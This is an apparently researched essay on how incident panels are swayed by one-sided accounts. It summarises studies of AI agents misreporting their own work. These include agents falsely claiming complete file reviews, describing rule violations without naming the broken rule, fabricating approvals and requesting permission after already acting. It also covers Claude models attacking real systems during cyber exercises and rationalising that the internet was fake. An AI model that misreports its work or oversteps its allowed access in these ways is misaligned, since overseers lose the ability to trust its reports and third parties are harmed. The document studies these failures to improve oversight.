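The one-sided readers were also slightly more confident. Each student gave a range meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true vote. The ranges averaged 10.4 votes for students who had seen one side and 11.1 for those who had seen both. The one-sided predictions were no more accurate and, for the plaintiff's side, were less accurate. Brenner and colleagues suggest that people become confident when their information is consistent, as it is when they hear only one side, and that they have more doubt once they hear the other side's arguments.

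The gap between the two groups varied considerably across the six cases. It was largest where both sides had strong arguments and smallest where one side was clearly ahead. With so few cases the pattern is tentative, but if it holds, it would be a problem for a panel. An agent that had destroyed a customer's data would gain little from a good explanation, but a one-sided explanation could have much more effect in a case like the billing run, where the agent did useful work by questionable means.

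Because the students already had all the facts, the experiment also bears on a panel that receives the complete log with the agent's explanation. Unless the company asked someone to write an opposing argument, the panel reads only the agent's argument about those facts.

### Facts that never come to mind

The first account of the billing run omits some of the facts. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, studied that problem in an experiment at the University of Bonn. He used numbers so that he could calculate exactly what each participant should believe.

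A computer drew six numbers, each 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150, and participants earned money by estimating the average. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. An automated source then showed them more of the numbers. If they had guessed "above", it showed every remaining number over 100 and held back the low ones, except when it needed some to bring the total shown to three. If they had guessed "below", it did the reverse. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting.

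In one task, the first number was 150 and the source then showed 110, 150 and 110. Two numbers were missing. The source would have shown anything above 100, so both had to be 50, 70 or 90, which makes 70 the best guess for each. The correct estimate was therefore

(150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110

Someone who forgot the missing numbers and averaged the four visible ones would answer 130. The 74 people who did the task in this form gave an average answer of 119.4. A control group of 38 saw the same four numbers with a 70 in place of each missing one, and gave an average answer of 109.8.

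Enke put the answers from all eight tasks on a scale where 0 means correcting fully for the missing numbers and 1 means ignoring them. People who saw selected numbers scored 0.4 to 0.6 higher than the control group, depending on the method of analysis.

That average combines very different responses. Enke looked for a consistent method in each person's answers, pooling this group with two others who did similar versions of the task. He found that 53% of people used a consistent method, and of those, 87% either corrected fully or didn't correct at all. Very few made a consistent partial correction. Some members of a five-person panel might therefore allow for everything the first account leaves out while others take it at face value, and they could argue about the agent for a long time before noticing this difference.

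Enke's follow-up experiments suggest that most people who failed to correct for the missing numbers did so because they hadn't thought about them at all, not because the reasoning was too hard. In one experiment, the source chose which numbers to show at random, so there was no slant to correct for, and participants only had to remember that the hidden numbers would average 100. Many still averaged only the numbers they could see. When Enke asked people directly for the average of numbers that were all above 100, or all below it, almost 80% answered correctly.

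He then changed how hard the visible numbers were to work with. Some participants saw sets such as 130, 130, 130 and 130, while others saw sets such as 150, 104, 148 and 114. In the tasks he compared, every missing number was a 70, so correcting for it was equally easy in both groups. People with the harder sets neglected the missing numbers more, by 0.2 to 0.3 on the same scale, even though they spent longer on the task. Working through the visible numbers seems to have kept them from thinking about the missing ones. A long technical incident report might likewise lead a conscientious reader to overlook what it omits, even if every detail is accurate and none was included to distract.

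Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, found strong evidence of the same neglect in an investment game where people could learn from other players' results. The bias was worse when the other players were more sophisticated. This fits the idea that people who choose more skilfully what to try leave behind more flattering results. An agent that takes on only the jobs it can finish would build up a similarly flattering record, even if nothing it wrote was misleading.

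### Trusting silence

In Enke's experiment, a computer followed a fixed rule and gained nothing from anyone's mistakes. When people decide what to withhold, the unravelling argument predicts that almost all of them will disclose.

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a simple game in which one player held private information and chose whether to disclose it, and a second player had to act with or without it. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the second players weren't suspicious enough of silence, so withholding bad news benefited the informed players.

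The informed players anticipated this. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. The excessive trust and the withholding therefore reinforce each other, and the disclosure that theory predicts never fully develops. In the billing run, an agent that mentions neither the login nor the deleted test relies on similar trust, whether or not it internally represents the reader's reaction.

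Jin and colleagues found this excessive trust when receivers didn't get repeated feedback. Feedback helped less in Enke's experiment. He gave one group six practice tasks and told them the right answers and what their own answers would have earned. They still neglected the missing numbers in later tasks as much as the other participants did. The two experiments used different games, so it is hard to say how much feedback people need. Panels that judge AI incidents will probably get very little, because they see few cases and, if nobody discovers an omission, they will count the decision as a success.

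### When the account is already a story

The log of the billing run lists what happened and when, but it doesn't connect the refused login at action 13 with the deleted test at action 35. An incident explanation can connect them by supplying a goal, an obstacle and a reason: the agent was trying to finish the repair, couldn't see the data it needed, and assumed the deployment team's login was available to the project.

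Research on juries suggests that people need a story to reach a decision, and will build one if nobody provides it. In *Evidence Evaluation in Complex Decision Making*, Pennington and Hastie (1986) studied people from jury pools who each decided on a verdict alone. They concluded that a juror first arranges the evidence into a story and then picks the verdict that the story fits best. In a law review article, Hastie and Pennington make the more general claim that people construct an intermediate summary of the evidence and base the final decision on it instead of the raw evidence.

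If that is right, whoever supplies the story has done much of the decider's work. Pennington and Hastie tested this by changing the order in which mock jurors received the evidence. They presented each side's evidence either in story order, following the sequence of the original events, or in witness order, scattered across the testimony as at the original trial. According to OnFiction's *Juries and Stories* (2011), a blog post about the research, 78% of participants voted guilty when the prosecution's evidence came in story order and the defence's in witness order. Guilty verdicts were least common when the researchers swapped the orders.

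The evidence was the same, and participants remembered it equally well, according to a later report by the same researchers, so forgetting doesn't explain why the scattered side lost. People seem to have had more trouble making a story out of its evidence.

The stories also affected what people thought they had been told. OnFiction reports that in another experiment, people who voted not guilty remembered more of the evidence that belonged to the not-guilty story. They also falsely remembered more statements that followed from the story but had never been in the evidence. A panel member who has read that the agent thought the login was available might later sincerely misremember a line in the log where somebody made it available.

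A panel that receives an agent's explanation along with the raw log is much like the jurors in the lopsided condition of the jury experiment. It gets the case for the agent as a story, but has to find and connect the few lines among 40 that make the case against it. The contrast would be greater in a real run with thousands of actions. One simple response is to have someone else turn the log into a story before the panel meets, although that person will also have to choose what to include.

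In the jury research, participants' decisions followed the story model when they judged the whole case at the end, but looked more like a running tally when they judged after each block of evidence. A panel that recorded an opinion on the login and another on the deleted test before reading any explanation might be swayed less by how coherent the explanation was. This would extend the finding to a very different kind of case, and a running tally also has a weakness, because some actions make sense only in light of later ones.

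### How much depends on conversation

All of these effects occurred without a conversation. The students read a few sentences about the disease on paper, the mock jurors couldn't question the witnesses, and the people who read one-sided accounts had no lawyer to answer their doubts. A firewall that blocked conversation would not have changed any of these experiments.

Having actors perform the arguments didn't seem to matter much either. Brenner and colleagues repeated their study with 203 students, who watched videos of actors playing the lawyers in two of the cases and arguing for nearly four minutes a side. The gap between those who saw the plaintiff's lawyer and those who saw the defendant's was nearly 5 votes out of 20. In a later experiment, students at a different university read short written arguments for the same two cases, and the gap was 7.1. A page or less of writing was clearly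 enough to produce a gap, though this doesn't prove that text is stronger than speech, because the two groups of students may have differed in other ways.

Enke's information source waited for the participant's first guess and then showed numbers that agreed with it, an advantage that a firewall would remove. However, people also overlooked missing numbers when the source chose at random. An author who doesn't know what readers think can therefore still count on many of them to overlook what is missing, and only needs to decide which way to slant the rest. For a system reporting on itself, the fairly obvious choice is to slant it in its own favor.

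These experiments can't show how much of an AI system's influence would remain with a firewall in place. To measure that, researchers have to give some people a model's written case, let others discuss the same question with the same model, and compare how much each group's views change. When consultants pushed back against GPT-4, it responded with longer and more insistent arguments, which is a reason to expect that conversation adds some influence beyond the written case.

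### Whether warnings, expertise and higher stakes help

The simplest remedy in this research is to ask readers about the arguments they haven't seen. In their last experiment, Brenner and colleagues had 149 students read one side of each of the two cases. Half of them predicted the jury's vote immediately. The other half first rated whether the arguments they hadn't seen would be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. Doing this rating first cut the gap between the predictions of the plaintiff's readers and the defendant's readers from 7.1 votes to 2.7.

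The students rated the missing side as only slightly weaker than the one they had read. So they already believed the other side had a good case, but this belief had little effect on their predictions until someone asked about it.

Enke got a similar result with a one-line hint to pay attention to the numbers the source hadn't shown. Average neglect fell from 0.50 to 0.30, and the median from 0.50 to 0.10. The hint helped many people a lot but didn't help others.

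Both remedies directed people to the missing material as they made their judgments. Participants in both studies had known from the start that the information was, in general, selective, but that wasn't enough. A label such as "written by the system under review" therefore probably wouldn't help a panel much. Asking each member to write down how strong a case a critic could make from the same log would be closer to what worked.

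A hint is also less useful outside the laboratory. Enke's participants knew how many numbers were missing and roughly what they must be, but a reader of the first account of the billing run doesn't know that there was a 25th test. Enke notes that he made the problem reasonably simple and that it is probably much harder in real life. A reminder to think about missing facts also can't counter the framing in the second account, which leaves out no important facts.

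It is less clear how far expertise would protect a panel. Most participants in these studies were students, and the jurors were members of the public. An engineer who reads "All 24 tests pass" may well ask how many there were the day before. In Enke's data, people with better school grades and people who took longer neglected the missing numbers less, but the effect of time was small. If it was causal, a person who ignored the missing numbers completely would have needed about four extra minutes per task to correct for them fully, and the average task took 48 seconds. General ability and care seem to help somewhat, but they are different from knowing how agents tend to go wrong.

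The stakes were also low. The students in Brenner's study took part for course credit. Enke's participants could earn up to €18 for an accurate estimate, and their errors were expensive on that scale, since those who saw selected numbers had an expected profit of €6.33, compared with €10.32 for the control group. A board that has to defend its decision in public has far more reason to be careful. But Enke's participants mostly failed to think of the missing numbers, and wanting the right answer more might not have brought them to mind. None of these experiments required people to justify their judgments to anyone, so they don't show whether accountability helps.

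They also did not use a text in which the author graded its own work. Suppose the agent had ended the first account with "Quality of work: 9 out of 10". If people form estimates from the figures in front of them, as many of Enke's participants did, that 9 could strongly influence a reader who has no other figure. It could also make the reader suspicious, since people expect authors to flatter themselves.

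Discussion among panel members might reveal what one of them has missed. In an earlier version of his experiment, Enke showed participants the estimates of two other people who had received the same selected numbers, and let them revise their own. Most kept their first answer. But they saw only the others' estimates, not their reasons, so a panel whose members explain their reasoning might do better.

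A weak one-sided argument can also backfire. McKenzie, Lee and Chen (2002) ran four experiments on how people's confidence changes as they hear two sides of a dispute. A case that independent judges considered weak support for one side often made people more confident in the other side. An agent that gave a weak excuse for the deleted test might therefore be judged more harshly than one that offered no defence, at least by a panel that had already heard the case against it. A panel that had heard only the agent's account would have no opposing case to become more confident in.

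## What AI agents leave out when they report on their own work

The people in these experiments read one-sided accounts that researchers had written or selected. In 2026, several groups studied how often AI agents produce such accounts on their own by comparing agents' final reports with records of what the agents did. They found false claims, omissions, and justifications that made a broken rule sound acceptable, at rates that varied greatly with the model and the task.

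### False claims

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models long but feasible reading jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service from 100 program files or checking 240 mathematical proofs before sign-off. The prompts asked the agent to explain how it had scoped its review, and didn't push it to cheat or conceal anything. For the commercial models, all the files for a job fitted into the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once.

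Software then worked out which files the agent had opened, counting a file as opened if the agent had received even one line unique to it. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 774 of 1,140 runs, or 67.9%. In 409 of those 774 runs, they still claimed a complete review. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read them all in full. Claude Opus 5 opened 175 of 221 program files and wrote that it had read every one, "not a sample".

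These claims hid defects that the researchers had planted in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 77%, probably in part because many of them were checking the proofs, where the defects were hard to spot. But their readers at least knew that the rest still needed checking.

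The jobs were deliberately demanding. Smyth and colleagues found that simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they warn against applying their rates to all agent work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) offer a better guide to ordinary use in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They sampled 435 reports from logged conversations between developers and coding agents, checked each against the actions that preceded it, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). About one in five individual claims was false or unsupported, a figure derived here from the accuracy scores that the paper gives for an automated detector.

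Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. Often the supporting evidence was real but belonged to something else. One agent reported that a fix was live and healthy in production, but the healthy result came from the previous version. Another merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent the result to the wrong place. A board that spot-checked only whether the tests had passed would miss this error.

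In both cases, the error emerged because a user kept asking questions. Dealing with a disputed claim took 4.3 further user messages on average, and nearly 13 minutes of the agent's working time. Deciders separated from the agent by a firewall cannot question it in this way.

False claims about broken rules bear more directly on a decision to suspend a system. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, put twelve open models, whose weights anyone can download, to work in seven invented organisations. The agent could finish each job only by breaking a rule, for example by releasing a payment that still lacked a second signature. In half of the main runs, the instructions told the agent not to stop until the job was complete, and software sent it back to work if it did. Tool logs showed whether the agent had broken the rule. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, then sorted the final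 reports from 178 violations into five types. Added up over the twelve models, the results were:

| What the agent did in its final report | Reports |
|---|---|
| Claimed to have followed the rule | 60 |
| Described the action without calling it a violation | 49 |
| Disclosed the violation and justified it | 43 |
| Disclosed the violation plainly | 24 |
| Left the violation out | 2 |

In one run, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b published a status update without the required sign-off, which notified more than 6,000 email subscribers. But its report listed the update as a draft awaiting sign-off. Lee and colleagues took the 178 cases from tasks where the model broke the rule only when it had instructions to keep going, so the cases are not a random sample of violations.

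An agent can also leave evidence that supports its false report. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) tested four open models on tasks where a single fact, such as a line in a policy, determines whether an action is allowed. In one episode, Meta's Muse Glimmer shut down a group of computers that another team had reserved, and acknowledged in its reasoning text that this broke the policy. It then asked for permission to shut them down, as if it hadn't already done so. The request failed, and the agent reported that it had not gone ahead with the shutdown. An investigator who found the request and the refusal on file would think the agent had been careful, unless they also compared the timestamps.

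Fayyazi and colleagues examined 1,081 violations in which the agent had already seen the deciding fact. After a late request for permission, 70% of the reports were false, compared with 8% otherwise. The gap partly reflects which models made late requests. Muse Glimmer made them in 43% of its violations, and about 70% of its reports were false whether or not it had asked late. The other models seldom asked late and had far fewer false reports overall. Among violations by the same model on the same kind of task, false reports were 2.8 times as likely after a late request, down from nearly nine times in the overall comparison.

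### Omissions

In another 213 of the 774 incomplete reviews in the file-review tests, the agent's report neither explicitly claimed full coverage nor mentioned the gap. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was accurate, but compiling a file doesn't show the agent its contents, and the agent had never opened 85 of the modules. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it had "cross-checked" 240 proofs after opening 21. Like "All 24 tests pass" in the billing example, these sentences imply more than they state. Agents that left out the gap in this way missed 42% of the planted defects.

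Dividing the work among several agents changed what was wrong with their reports. In a separate experiment with six commercial models, Smyth and colleagues either required or forbade agents to hand parts of the job to subagents, which are helper agents that report back to the main one. Requiring subagents cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. Among the incomplete reviews, explicit false claims fell from 60.5% to 50.3%, but omissions rose from about 20% to 43.5%. Across all 600 runs, misleading reports fell from 46% to about 31%. A board would receive fewer misleading reports, but a larger share of them would contain no false sentence for a fact-checker to find.

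The agents in Lee and colleagues' study almost never left out the violation altogether. Much more often, they described the action but left out the rule it broke. A reader who knows that a payment needs two signatures will notice the problem in "released the payment", while anyone else will see a routine step. Members of a safety board, who may oversee dozens of departments, will often not know the rule.

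### Justifications

About a quarter of the reports in the same study disclosed the violation and gave a reason for it. A board that reads such a report at least learns what happened, and the reason may be fair. But some agents made up the reason. Muse Glimmer added a note to a regulatory return saying that the chief financial officer had approved it by email, then submitted it without the officer's signature. No such approval existed, but the agent presented it as fact in its final report. Google's Gemma 4 12B paid out a research grant with one signature missing, using a method meant only for re-sending returned payments. It had noted this restriction in its reasoning text, yet it reported that it had followed the documentation.

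Some evidence suggests that older commercial models also give false justifications. Fayyazi and colleagues examined published customer-service runs by four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. Before 26% of the 227 changes that broke company policy, the agent told the customer something false that made the change look permissible, such as that a booking was less than 24 hours old. It never did this before any of the 667 permitted changes. The researchers conclude that the agents fabricated the authorization, but an honest mistake could produce the same pattern, because an agent that misread the booking date would state it wrongly and then make a change it shouldn't.

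Agents also give reasons for their choices other than the real ones. In *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026), employees' personal agents had to agree on who would do which tasks. Two employees had told friends privately that they would not work with a colleague because of harassment. Their agents could read those messages, had instructions to keep such matters confidential, and faced repeated questions about why they preferred one task. Of the 135 agents on open models that tried to avoid the colleague, 107 either gave false reasons or presented a true but secondary consideration as their actual reason.

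A tactful human assistant might well have made an excuse in the same position, so this is weak evidence about self-serving reports. It is more relevant to incident explanations, because an agent asked why it did something may give a different, plausible reason when the real one is awkward, even if nobody told it to deceive.

### How much models differ

The models in the file-review tests differed in how often they misled their readers and how they did it. The table shows how seven of them reported on reviews they had left incomplete.

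| Model | Admitted the gap | Did not mention it | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 35% | 13% | 52% |
| Grok 4.6 | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17% | 19% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 10% | 56% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 4% | 40% | 56% |

Across all twelve models, between 59% and 96% of these reports were misleading. Grok 4.6 would score very well on a test for false statements alone, but its reports mentioned the gap less often than Claude Opus 5's did.

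Some models usually disclose their rule violations. In Unfinished-Bench, the six models with the lowest violation rates disclosed the violation in 43 of 59 judged reports, with or without a justification, compared with 24 of 119 for the six with the highest rates. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B disclosed 9 of its 10 violations and never falsely claimed to have followed the rule.

But a good result on one test may not carry over to another. Four models took part in both of the studies of rule-breaking:

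| Model | False reports in *The Agent Knew* | False claims of compliance in Unfinished-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 71% | 12 of 19 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 46% | 0 of 10 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 7% | 9 of 20 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 5% | 12 of 20 |

Only Muse Glimmer was unreliable in both studies. Unfinished-Bench's samples are small and the two studies define a false report slightly differently, but that probably doesn't fully explain the reversals. Like Shin's experiments, the reversals are a reason not to assume that an error rate measured on one kind of task applies to another.

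The four models in the table have roughly 20 to 30 billion weights, far fewer than the largest open models. The finding about late permission requests comes only from models of this size, so it may not hold for leading commercial systems. Unfinished-Bench includes some larger models but no proprietary ones. Generalising from its worst performers would also be misleading. When instructed to keep going, gpt-oss-120b broke 90% of the rules it had to find in a document, while GLM 5.3 broke 1%.

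The findings on incomplete reviews apply to larger systems, since eight of the twelve models were commercial ones from 2026. In the experiment with subagents, more capable models within the Claude and GPT families were not consistently more honest about files they had left unopened. There are also signs of trouble among the most capable models. Fayyazi and colleagues quote OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying that the company shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of "how it communicates back to the user".

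### How reliable the judgments are

Most of these figures depend on how another language model classified the reports. In the file-review study, software checked whether the agent had opened every file, and Claude Opus 4.8 classified only how the agent had described its coverage. When the researchers repeated each classification eight times, the model gave the same result every time for 91.1% of runs. Most of the disagreement was over whether a report contained a false claim or only an omission. This consistency does not establish that the classifications were correct, and Smyth and colleagues report no comparison with human readers.

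The same study could be biased for or against Claude models. A Claude model judged the reports and might have favoured those written by Claude models. But the researchers designed the tasks mainly by trying them out on Claude Opus, which might have made the tasks unusually hard for that model.

In Unfinished-Bench, two passes by the same judge agreed on the type of report in 18 of 21 runs. Again, this measures consistency.

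Fayyazi and colleagues tested their judge against separately labelled reports. About 90% of the reports it marked as false were false, and it caught about 87% of the false ones. A later blind audit suggested that the judge was too lenient in some conditions. In one group, 9 of 19 reports it had passed as candid contained a false statement. Correcting for such errors raised the estimated rate of false reports from 70% to 79% after a late permission request, and from 8% to 9% in other cases. However, the auditor was itself a language model.

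In Yang and colleagues' study, one author labelled the 435 sampled reports and another verified the labels, which is a weaker check than two independent readings. Two authors independently labelled the 339 admitted claims, and their agreement on the type of error averaged 0.76 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. These admitted claims can't show how common omissions are, because each case began with a user disputing something the agent had stated.

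METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* instead places each case in one of four deception tiers, according to how much oversight it would have taken to catch the agent. The lowest tier covers agents that stayed within bounds, and the highest covers those that resisted an active human investigation. Within a tier, the score depends on how hard the deception would have been to discover reliably, so a quiet omission could score higher than a blatant lie. This scoring suits a board that wants to know what it might miss.

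In 25 of METR's 44 incidents, the agent both deceived and went beyond its task, and in 5 of the 44 it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. These counts don't show how often such behavior occurs, because METR picked the cases from its own tests that seemed interesting and took most of the others from what companies had published.

### Explanations other than deceit

An agent may no longer have the relevant facts when it writes its report. In long runs, the software around a model often replaces earlier parts of the conversation with a summary, which could omit a broken rule. Fayyazi and colleagues tested a version of this explanation by inserting the true log of actions just before the agent wrote its report. After late permission requests, false reports fell only from 80% to 71%. Lost context therefore explains little of the false reporting in those tasks, though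 it could matter more in runs that last for days.

This explanation also fits the file reviews poorly. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. If they had simply lost count of the files, they should have made that mistake mostly when they were nearly finished.

Training offers a better explanation for these results. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that only looked successful. They also suggest that training could produce false claims even with perfect graders. If the training tasks were so easy that the model always did the work it reported, training would never have distinguished finishing a job from claiming to have finished it. A model that had learned only to make the claim would look honest until it was given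 a long, tedious job.

Better grading might fix the first problem, but fixing the second would also require training tasks hard enough that models sometimes fail to finish them. The study did not test either explanation. OpenAI has since trained models to admit failure, but when the three GPT-5.6 models it released later did not complete a review, they still misled readers about it 94% of the time.

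Some agents may believe what they report. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof to check, it sometimes restated the faulty step in its correct form and then certified the proof. The model may have recognised a familiar argument and filled in what it should contain. In Unfinished-Bench, the judge classed 37 of the 178 violations as tests or mistakes, so some of the false claims of compliance may have been sincere. Ignorance of the rule is a less likely explanation, because in 87 of 98 judged violations of a rule in an internal document, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it.

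To look for signs that the models had registered the deciding fact, Fayyazi and colleagues also used a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to try to recover it from each model's internal activity at the moment of the violation. The probe's success rate was 0.94 for Muse Glimmer, 0.81 for Qwen 3.8, 0.69 for Gemma 4 and 0.03 for gpt-oss. If models gave false reports mainly because they didn't know the fact, gpt-oss should have given them most often, but Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8 gave them far more often. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, and a failed probe may only mean that the model holds the fact in a form the probe can't read.

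A misleading report can also fall between deceit and honest error. Taraz and colleagues found that agents often acknowledged evidence against their own claim in their reasoning text and then concluded that the claim was not false. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning in people. An agent that reasons this way can mislead a board as badly as one that lies, but an investigator who searches its transcript for an admission of lying won't find one.

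## When investigators accept the model's account of its motives

A complete transcript shows an investigator everything an agent did, but not necessarily why. The agent's own text usually gives a reason, which may fit the record very well. In July 2026 Anthropic accepted such a reason for a series of real cyberattacks by its Claude models, but it changed its mind in September.

### Persuading with an explanation

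In the economic models described earlier, the sender controls what the receiver learns. In *Using Models to Persuade*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021) study a sender whose audience already has the data, so the sender can only propose an interpretation. The audience members compare it with their own and adopt whichever makes the known facts more probable.

Suppose a panel thinks an agent is equally likely to be careful or reckless, and then learns that it broke into a stranger's server during a security exercise. The panel assumes that a careful agent would do this 2% of the time and a reckless one 30%. On that view, the probability of the break-in was

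0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.16

and the probability that the agent is careful drops to 0.01 / 0.16, or about 6%.

The agent then explains that its instructions described everything within reach as part of the exercise, so almost any agent would have broken in. If careful and reckless agents would both break in 90% of the time, this explanation fits the facts far better than the panel's own view. The panel adopts it, and the probability that the agent is careful returns to 50%, although the agent hasn't disputed any facts. A panel that judges only by fit also ignores that the agent wrote its explanation after the break-in, knowing which facts it had to fit.

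An explanation can move the panel only so far. Let *p* be the prior probability that the agent is careful, *F* the probability of the break-in under the explanation, and *b* the panel's belief that the agent is careful once it accepts the explanation. The probability that the agent is careful and also breaks in is *F* × *b*, which can't be more than *p*, so *b* ≤ *p* / *F*. With a prior of 0.5, if the panel's own interpretation had given the break-in a probability of 0.8, a rival explanation would need to fit at least that well, and could raise the panel's belief to at most 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. If the panel's interpretation had given it a probability of only 0.16, the limit would be above 1, so the right explanation could make the panel certain that the agent is careful. People are easiest to persuade when they have no good explanation of their own, which is common when judging an AI incident.

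In *Narrative Persuasion* (2023), Barron and Fries report a laboratory experiment in which advisers proposed explanations of data that investors could see for themselves. The explanations shifted the investors' beliefs, and explanations that fitted the data better were more persuasive. The advisers seemed to expect this, because they tailored their explanations to the data.

### Anthropic's July diagnosis

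The Claude attacks happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes how three models then broke into the systems of three organisations.

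Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target. An internal research model couldn't reach its target and broke into an unrelated company's application. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure.

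Anthropic explained the attacks mainly by what the models believed. The prompts had said there was no internet access, so the models, "arguably reasonably", took the real systems they found for parts of the exercise. The company therefore considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the model). In terms of the panel example, on this explanation any model with the same prompt would be likely to carry out the attacks, so they reveal little about the character of these three.

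Some facts in the same report fitted Anthropic's diagnosis less well. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if this were the real internet. It then decided that the internet was fake, partly because it didn't recognise the certificate authorities (the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites), though they were genuine. It also took the systems' 2026 date as proof of staging, although the year was 2026. Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever it believed, but kept to its overall diagnosis.

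That July, critics outside the company objected that a model's chain of thought doesn't capture everything that determines its actions, and that nobody has a reliable way to establish what a model believes. They asked whether Anthropic had examined the models' internal activity or inserted a line such as "this looks like the real world" to see whether the attack stopped. They also doubted one of the report's more hopeful observations, that the newest of the three models had stopped once it recognised a real target. The models had faced three different situations, and this one had scanned about 9,000 targets before it stopped. Other readers were more willing to accept that the models had simply been confused.

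The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, was more cautious about a separate attack in its own exercises, in which Mythos 5 used false identities to pressure a software maintainer. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes the institute in early August as not yet sure when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed in a fictional scenario.

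By 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributed its incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. It still listed as an open question whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that the systems were real. Nine days later, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it withdrew the July interpretation and expressed regret for "strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed".

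### The same evidence without the story

Mythos 5 could have made an honest mistake if the evidence was hard to interpret. To check, Anthropic showed the tool outputs from the PyPI run one at a time to separate copies of the model, without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly labelled incoming evidence as real at only three actions (1%). It described the evidence as part of the simulation at 72% of actions and did not address whether it was real at the other 27%.

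The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the copies answered a direct question, whereas the model in the run commented unprompted while carrying out an attack. Excluding the actions where it took no position does little to strengthen its case, though, because about 98% of the remaining comments still described the environment as simulated.

A more serious objection is that the copies hadn't read the prompt. The operators had told the model in the run that there was no internet, and some of the gap could come from reasonable trust in that statement. The test shows that the model could recognise the signs and that something in its context outweighed them, but it doesn't show whether the model had a fair reason to doubt the signs or only a convenient one.

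The internal research model did better on the same comparison. While considering whether the internet was real, it labelled 31% of the evidence as real, compared with 66% for a separate copy. The research model also tested whether the internet was real, which Mythos 5 never did systematically.

### Changing the evidence and running the model again

If a false belief caused the attack, correcting the belief should stop it. Anthropic tested this by resampling, which means running the model again from a chosen point in the transcript, often after editing what it sees. The researchers used two points, one while Mythos 5 was still exploring and one just before it committed to publishing the package. They edited the preceding output to make the internet look more real or more fake, for example with real or fake certificate information, and let the model continue for five turns.

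At the later point, evidence of a real internet raised the share of runs in which the model said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The model acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs either way. At the earlier point, it did so in roughly 74% to 89% of runs, again with no significant difference between the real and fake versions. In one run, the model wrote that it was probably looking at the real package index or a very complete simulation, and was "proceeding regardless".

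This is the strongest evidence against the July explanation, because the stated belief changed a great deal and the behaviour didn't. But belief did have some effect. When the researchers added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. Mythos 5 seems to have carried on despite any doubts unless the possibility of a simulation was ruled out.

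A reminder of the rules had a similar effect, but it wore off quickly. The researchers inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the message came immediately before its next turn, but in 40% when three of its own turns came in between. Anthropic suspects that this "momentum effect" also shaped how the model read new evidence.

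The other two incidents produced different results. Opus 4.7 had written plainly that its target was a real company, so adding a record showing that the business had existed for years made little difference. The model acted against the company in about 67% of replays with the record, compared with 69% of unmodified replays. A banner on the company's system prohibiting access cut the figure to about 23%, and most of the remaining actions were reading. A forceful note from the operator cut it to zero. For this model, the stated belief that it had permission does seem to have mattered, though it raised the question of ownership or permission in its reasoning in only 1.5% of replays.

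The internal research model's decision to stop, which Anthropic had welcomed in July, turned out to be unusual. In replays from the point where it recognised a real company, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. But if whatever kept it going in one stretch also kept it going in the next, it might continue indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which assumption is closer to the truth.

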